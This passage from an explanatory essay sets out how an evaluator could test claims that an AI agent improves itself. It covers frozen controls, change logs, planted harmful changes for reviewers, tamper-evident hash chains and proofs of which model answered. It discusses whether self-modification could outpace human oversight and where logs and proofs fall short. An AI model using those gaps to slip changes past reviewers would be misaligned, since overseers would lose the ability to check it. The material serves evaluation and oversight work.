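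The customer-service agent whose score rose from 60% to 72% presents the same problem on a smaller scale. An evaluator with inside access could see which model was running in May and June, and how much computing each answer used. That would settle two of the rival explanations, much as METR used Anthropic's figures to rule out faster growth in training compute. The evaluator would still have to determine how much of the remaining gain came from the agent's own changes.

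In principle, it should be easier to check how much an agent contributed to its own improvement than how much AI contributed to a company's progress. A log can show whether the agent or an engineer wrote each change, and the developer can run a frozen copy of the agent on the same tasks for comparison. Nobody can compare Anthropic with a copy of the company that doesn't use AI. But staff may also suggest ideas to the agent, choose its tasks and remove its failures, so even an accurate log of who wrote each line could overstate what the agent did alone.

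Redaction could be a bigger problem. METR was able to publish a trend in benchmark scores because the scores reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models. For a self-extending agent, the most convincing evidence would be the changes themselves, which a competitor would want to copy. An evaluator might report that the agent had made 40 useful changes to itself without being able to describe any of them.

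An evaluation like METR's would also become outdated sooner for a self-extending agent. METR published its findings 85 days after starting work, and such an agent could have changed many times by then.

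## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim

An evaluator can work more slowly than an agent changes. If someone saves a complete copy of the agent every week, the evaluator can test those copies months later. But details such as who wrote a change or how much computing it took are lost if nobody records them at the time, so a good test starts keeping records before the agent begins changing itself.

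### A test that an evaluator could run

The evaluator and the developer first agree in writing on what belongs to the system, how long the test will last and how large a gain would count, so that neither can choose a convenient definition afterwards. The test then has six steps.

1. Record the starting version, including its weights, prompts, memory, tools, control program and settings.
2. Run two copies side by side on the same kind of work. One may change itself. The other is the frozen control, which gets the same computing budget.
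3. Log every change, with its author, its time and the computing it used. Also log what staff do, such as choosing tasks or rejecting an edit.
4. At regular intervals, test both copies on new held-out tasks.
5. Remove changes from the final version one at a time, and retest it to see which ones produced the gain.
6. Repeat the whole run from the same starting version.

The control's computing budget is easy to get wrong. It should match the agent's total, including the time the agent spends improving itself. If the agent uses 100 hours of processor time on customers' requests and another 50 on improving itself, the control should get 150 hours and may spend the extra 50 on more attempts at each task. The control may also write tools during a task, as long as it loses them afterwards. This makes the control hard to beat, but if the agent can't beat it, improving itself was no better than using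 the same processor time without any self-modification.

The held-out tasks have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. An agent that already scores 95% can gain at most five percentage points, so its progress will appear to slow even if it keeps improving. Suitable tasks may become harder to find, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

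Removing one change at a time can also mislead. If two tools do the same job, removing either one makes no difference, although removing both would. The evaluator should therefore also remove changes in groups and add single changes to the starting version. Changes to weights are harder to separate because later training updates build on earlier ones. To remove one update cleanly, the evaluator has to go back to the version before it and repeat the later training.

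Repeating the run guards against luck. A system with no real advantage would beat its control about half the time in a single run, but would win all five of five runs only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

The *Hyperagents* experiments already include several of these steps, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### What each result would mean

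| Part of the claim | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes itself | It differs from the starting version, and the log traces the differences to the agent | Staff wrote the changes that matter |
| It gains real ability | It beats the frozen control on new tasks, and the lead shrinks when the evaluator removes its changes | The control does equally well on the same budget |
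| The gains compound | Each later improver gets more out of the same starting system and budget | Later improvers do no better than earlier ones |
| The changes outpace checking | Important changes arrive faster than competent reviewers can evaluate them | Reviewers keep up and catch most of the bad changes |

Test scores alone can't show whether gains compound, because an agent's scores may rise more slowly even while it gets better at improving itself. The evaluator therefore needs to save copies of the agent at several dates, freeze them, and measure how much each one improves the original system, as in the improvement@k measurements.

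To test whether the system can outpace human oversight, the evaluator should time real reviewers and plant some harmful changes to see how many they catch. Only changes that matter should count, and step 5 helps identify those. The evaluator should also test whether adding reviewers helps the team keep up. If the team falls behind because the developer gave it only one hour a week, the result reflects that limit and doesn't show that people can't keep up.

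A negative result applies only to the system tested, with its particular model and computing budget. The same scaffold might do much better with a stronger model.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A shop's customer-service agent runs for eight months alongside a frozen control. Every two months, both attempt the same 1,000 new tasks.

| Month | Agent | Frozen control | Lead (points) | Increase in lead |
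|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 71% | 53% | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | 71% | 50% | 21 | 3 |
| 8 | 73% | 51% | 22 | 1 |

The agent's lead over the control grew by 12 points at first and then by only 6. Without the control, the agent would seem to speed up slightly over that period, because its own score rose by 10 points and then 11. But the control also did better in month 4, so those tasks were probably easier.

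The final lead is about ten standard errors, far too large to be luck. The slowdown is probably real too. The lead grew by 18 points in the first four months and 4 in the last four, a difference of 14 points, or about 2.9 standard errors. The lead also flattens out when measured as the share of the control's failures that the agent avoids, going from 23% to 38%, 42% and 45%, so the slowdown isn't just a result of the agent getting closer to 100%.

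The log lists 240 changes, two of them by an engineer. When the evaluator removes those two, the lead falls from 22 points to 18, so about 18 points come from the agent's own changes. Removing each change separately and testing the result on 1,000 tasks would take 240,000 attempts. The evaluator instead removes the changes in 12 groups of 20, which takes 12,000 attempts, and looks more closely at the groups that affect the lead most. One tool for tracing lost parcels accounts for nine points.

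The evaluator then gives the improvers from months 0, 4 and 8 each a copy of the original agent and two months' computing budget. They raise the agent's score by 12, 19 and 18 points respectively. The agent therefore became better at improving itself between months 0 and 4, but not between months 4 and 8.

The agent made about one change a day, and the reviewers could check five. They caught 18 of 20 planted harmful changes. That is a good result, but with so small a sample, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

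In four repeat runs, the agent again beats its control, and its progress again slows. The evaluator concludes that the agent changed itself and gained real ability. There is some evidence that the gains compounded, but this did not last, and the reviewers kept up with the changes. The developer could still truthfully announce that its AI "improves itself and has become better at doing so", but many readers would take that to mean much more than the evaluator found.

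### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product does better on new tasks | What changed and who changed it |
| Interface with version guarantees | Whether a later version beats an earlier one on the same tasks | Who made the later version |
| Logs and code changes | What changed, when, and who the log names as the author | Whether the log is complete and accurate |
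| Weights, with the scaffold | Whether the evaluator gets the same result in a new run | What happened in the developer's own run |
| Presence inside the company | What staff did that no log records | Whatever the company still withholds |

A version guarantee is a developer's promise to keep a named version unchanged and available. It lets outsiders test old and new versions on tasks written today. Without the guarantee, an evaluator can't be sure that tests on two different days covered the same system. The blogger Grace Kind complains that OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users. The guarantee also has to cover the scaffold, because an agent with fixed weights can still change its memory and tools.

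An evaluator who has the weights and scaffold depends least on the developer's word, because they can run both copies, write their own log and repeat the whole experiment. However, the agent will learn from the evaluator's tasks rather than real customers' tasks, so it may not improve in the same way.

Working inside a company doesn't automatically give evaluators the other kinds of access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The access Anthropic did give suited a study of how fast a company develops models. But testing a self-extending agent would mainly require its saved versions, its change log and permission to run copies.

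### Fingerprints and change logs

A few technical methods can reduce how much an evaluator has to take on trust. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Changing even one character or weight in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

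A developer can publish the fingerprint of its agent on May 1 without revealing the agent. An evaluator who later receives what the developer says is the May version can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the published one. For a very short file, such as a one-line lesson, the developer should first add random characters, because a competitor could otherwise guess likely lessons and see which one matches.

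A fingerprint shows whether two versions are identical but not how much they differ, since correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint as thoroughly as retraining the model does.

Fingerprints can also make a log tamper-evident, which means that outsiders can detect later changes to it. The program that keeps the log calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is the function that makes fingerprints, entryₙ is the newest entry and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint after the previous one. Suppose the developer sends the evaluator h₅₀. If an engineer later rewrites entry 40, then h₄₀ changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The altered log no longer produces the h₅₀ that the evaluator already has. Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes to code, links its records in a similar way.

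The chain protects log entries only after they are written. An engineer could write a lesson and log it as the agent's work, and the chain would preserve the false label. The developer can reduce this risk by having the agent's program sign its entries with a secret key that staff can't use, but that is hard to guarantee when the same staff run the computer.

Missing log entries are easier to catch. The evaluator takes the starting version, applies every logged change in order and compares the result's fingerprint with that of the running system. If the log leaves out a change that is still in the system, the fingerprints won't match. For changes to weights, the log needs to store the new weights, because repeating the same training doesn't always produce exactly the same ones.

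### Proving which model answered

An evaluator also needs to know that customers are getting the model the evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user can't reliably identify a model from its answers. A service could secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could tamper with the output. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider prove which model produced a reply while keeping the weights secret.

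*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a two-stage system for proving which model generated a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. Then, for each request, a graphics processor produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply, and the customer's computer checks that proof against the commitment. The proof is a zkSNARK, which shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

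Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens a second.
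- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.
- Proving a reply takes about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as producing it.

FlashProve's speed is a large advance. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best methods of this kind were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

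Proving every reply would still take too much computation, but the provider can make the proofs afterwards, so an evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its replies. If the evaluator demands proofs for 50 random past replies, the chance that all 50 came from the right model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the provider proved one reply in every thousand, its total processor time would rise by 7% to 9%.

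A checker with a trusted copy of the model can use a less demanding method called Activation-DiFR. As described by MATS, a research training programme, it compresses the model's internal calculations into small fingerprints for the checker to compare. From two tokens of output, it can detect almost perfectly whether a provider has substituted a version with its weights rounded to four bits. But most developers won't give outsiders a copy of their best models, and FlashProve works without one.

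FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. Many of the mathematics answers in the experiment by Fan and colleagues were over four times as long, and working agents often read far more than that. Each new set of weights also needs its own commitment. If an agent of this size changed its weights 40 times a day, preparing the commitments for one day's changes would take one such machine 26 hours.

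The software could also contain mistakes. Claude helped Anthropic build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the software's main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec says that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and that the team doesn't promise they match. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

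A proof of which model answered leaves most of the self-extension claim untested. When the meeting-room agent stored its lesson about dates, its weights didn't change, so proofs from before and after the lesson would match the same commitment. They would rule out a secret new model as the cause of the improvement, but wouldn't show what else the scaffold had put in the prompt, or whether the agent or an engineer had written the lesson.

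If the weights change, replies from the new model will not match the old commitment. The evaluator then knows that the provider is running different weights, but not who changed them or why. Even a proof that a certain training program produced the new weights would not show who decided to run it.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Much of the test doesn't require publishing the agent's improvements, which partly answers the objection that it would expose developers' trade secrets. An evaluator can report the agent's lead over its control, the number of changes and the share that staff wrote. Evaluators can also keep information confidential. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and limits who within the organisation can see the most sensitive material.

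Experience with redaction is mixed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside these companies. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve what non-public evidence to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In its November assessment of Anthropic, however, METR lost most of its best evidence to redaction, though it could publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

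Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full report. Lawmakers could then examine evidence that the company won't publish, but outside researchers couldn't check it unless Congress released it.

Security is a stronger reason to refuse some kinds of access, because someone could steal any extra copy of a model's weights. The evaluator can avoid needing a copy by running the test on the developer's computers, using fingerprints to confirm that the developer used the agreed versions. The developer would then see the held-out tasks, so the evaluator could use each set only once. The test should also run in isolation, with limits agreed in advance, because it could be dangerous if the agent improves quickly.

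The full test would also be expensive. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, so five runs would cost about $110,000, and adding a control with the same budget for each run would bring the total to about $220,000. The test would also require staff time. By Bot Mutiny's figures, METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year.

For a company that tells investors its AI can improve itself, $220,000 is a small amount to spend on evidence. A company that only wants to know whether its agent's memory is worth keeping can run a much smaller test, with one frozen copy of the agent, a few hundred new questions and a record of who wrote each lesson in its memory.
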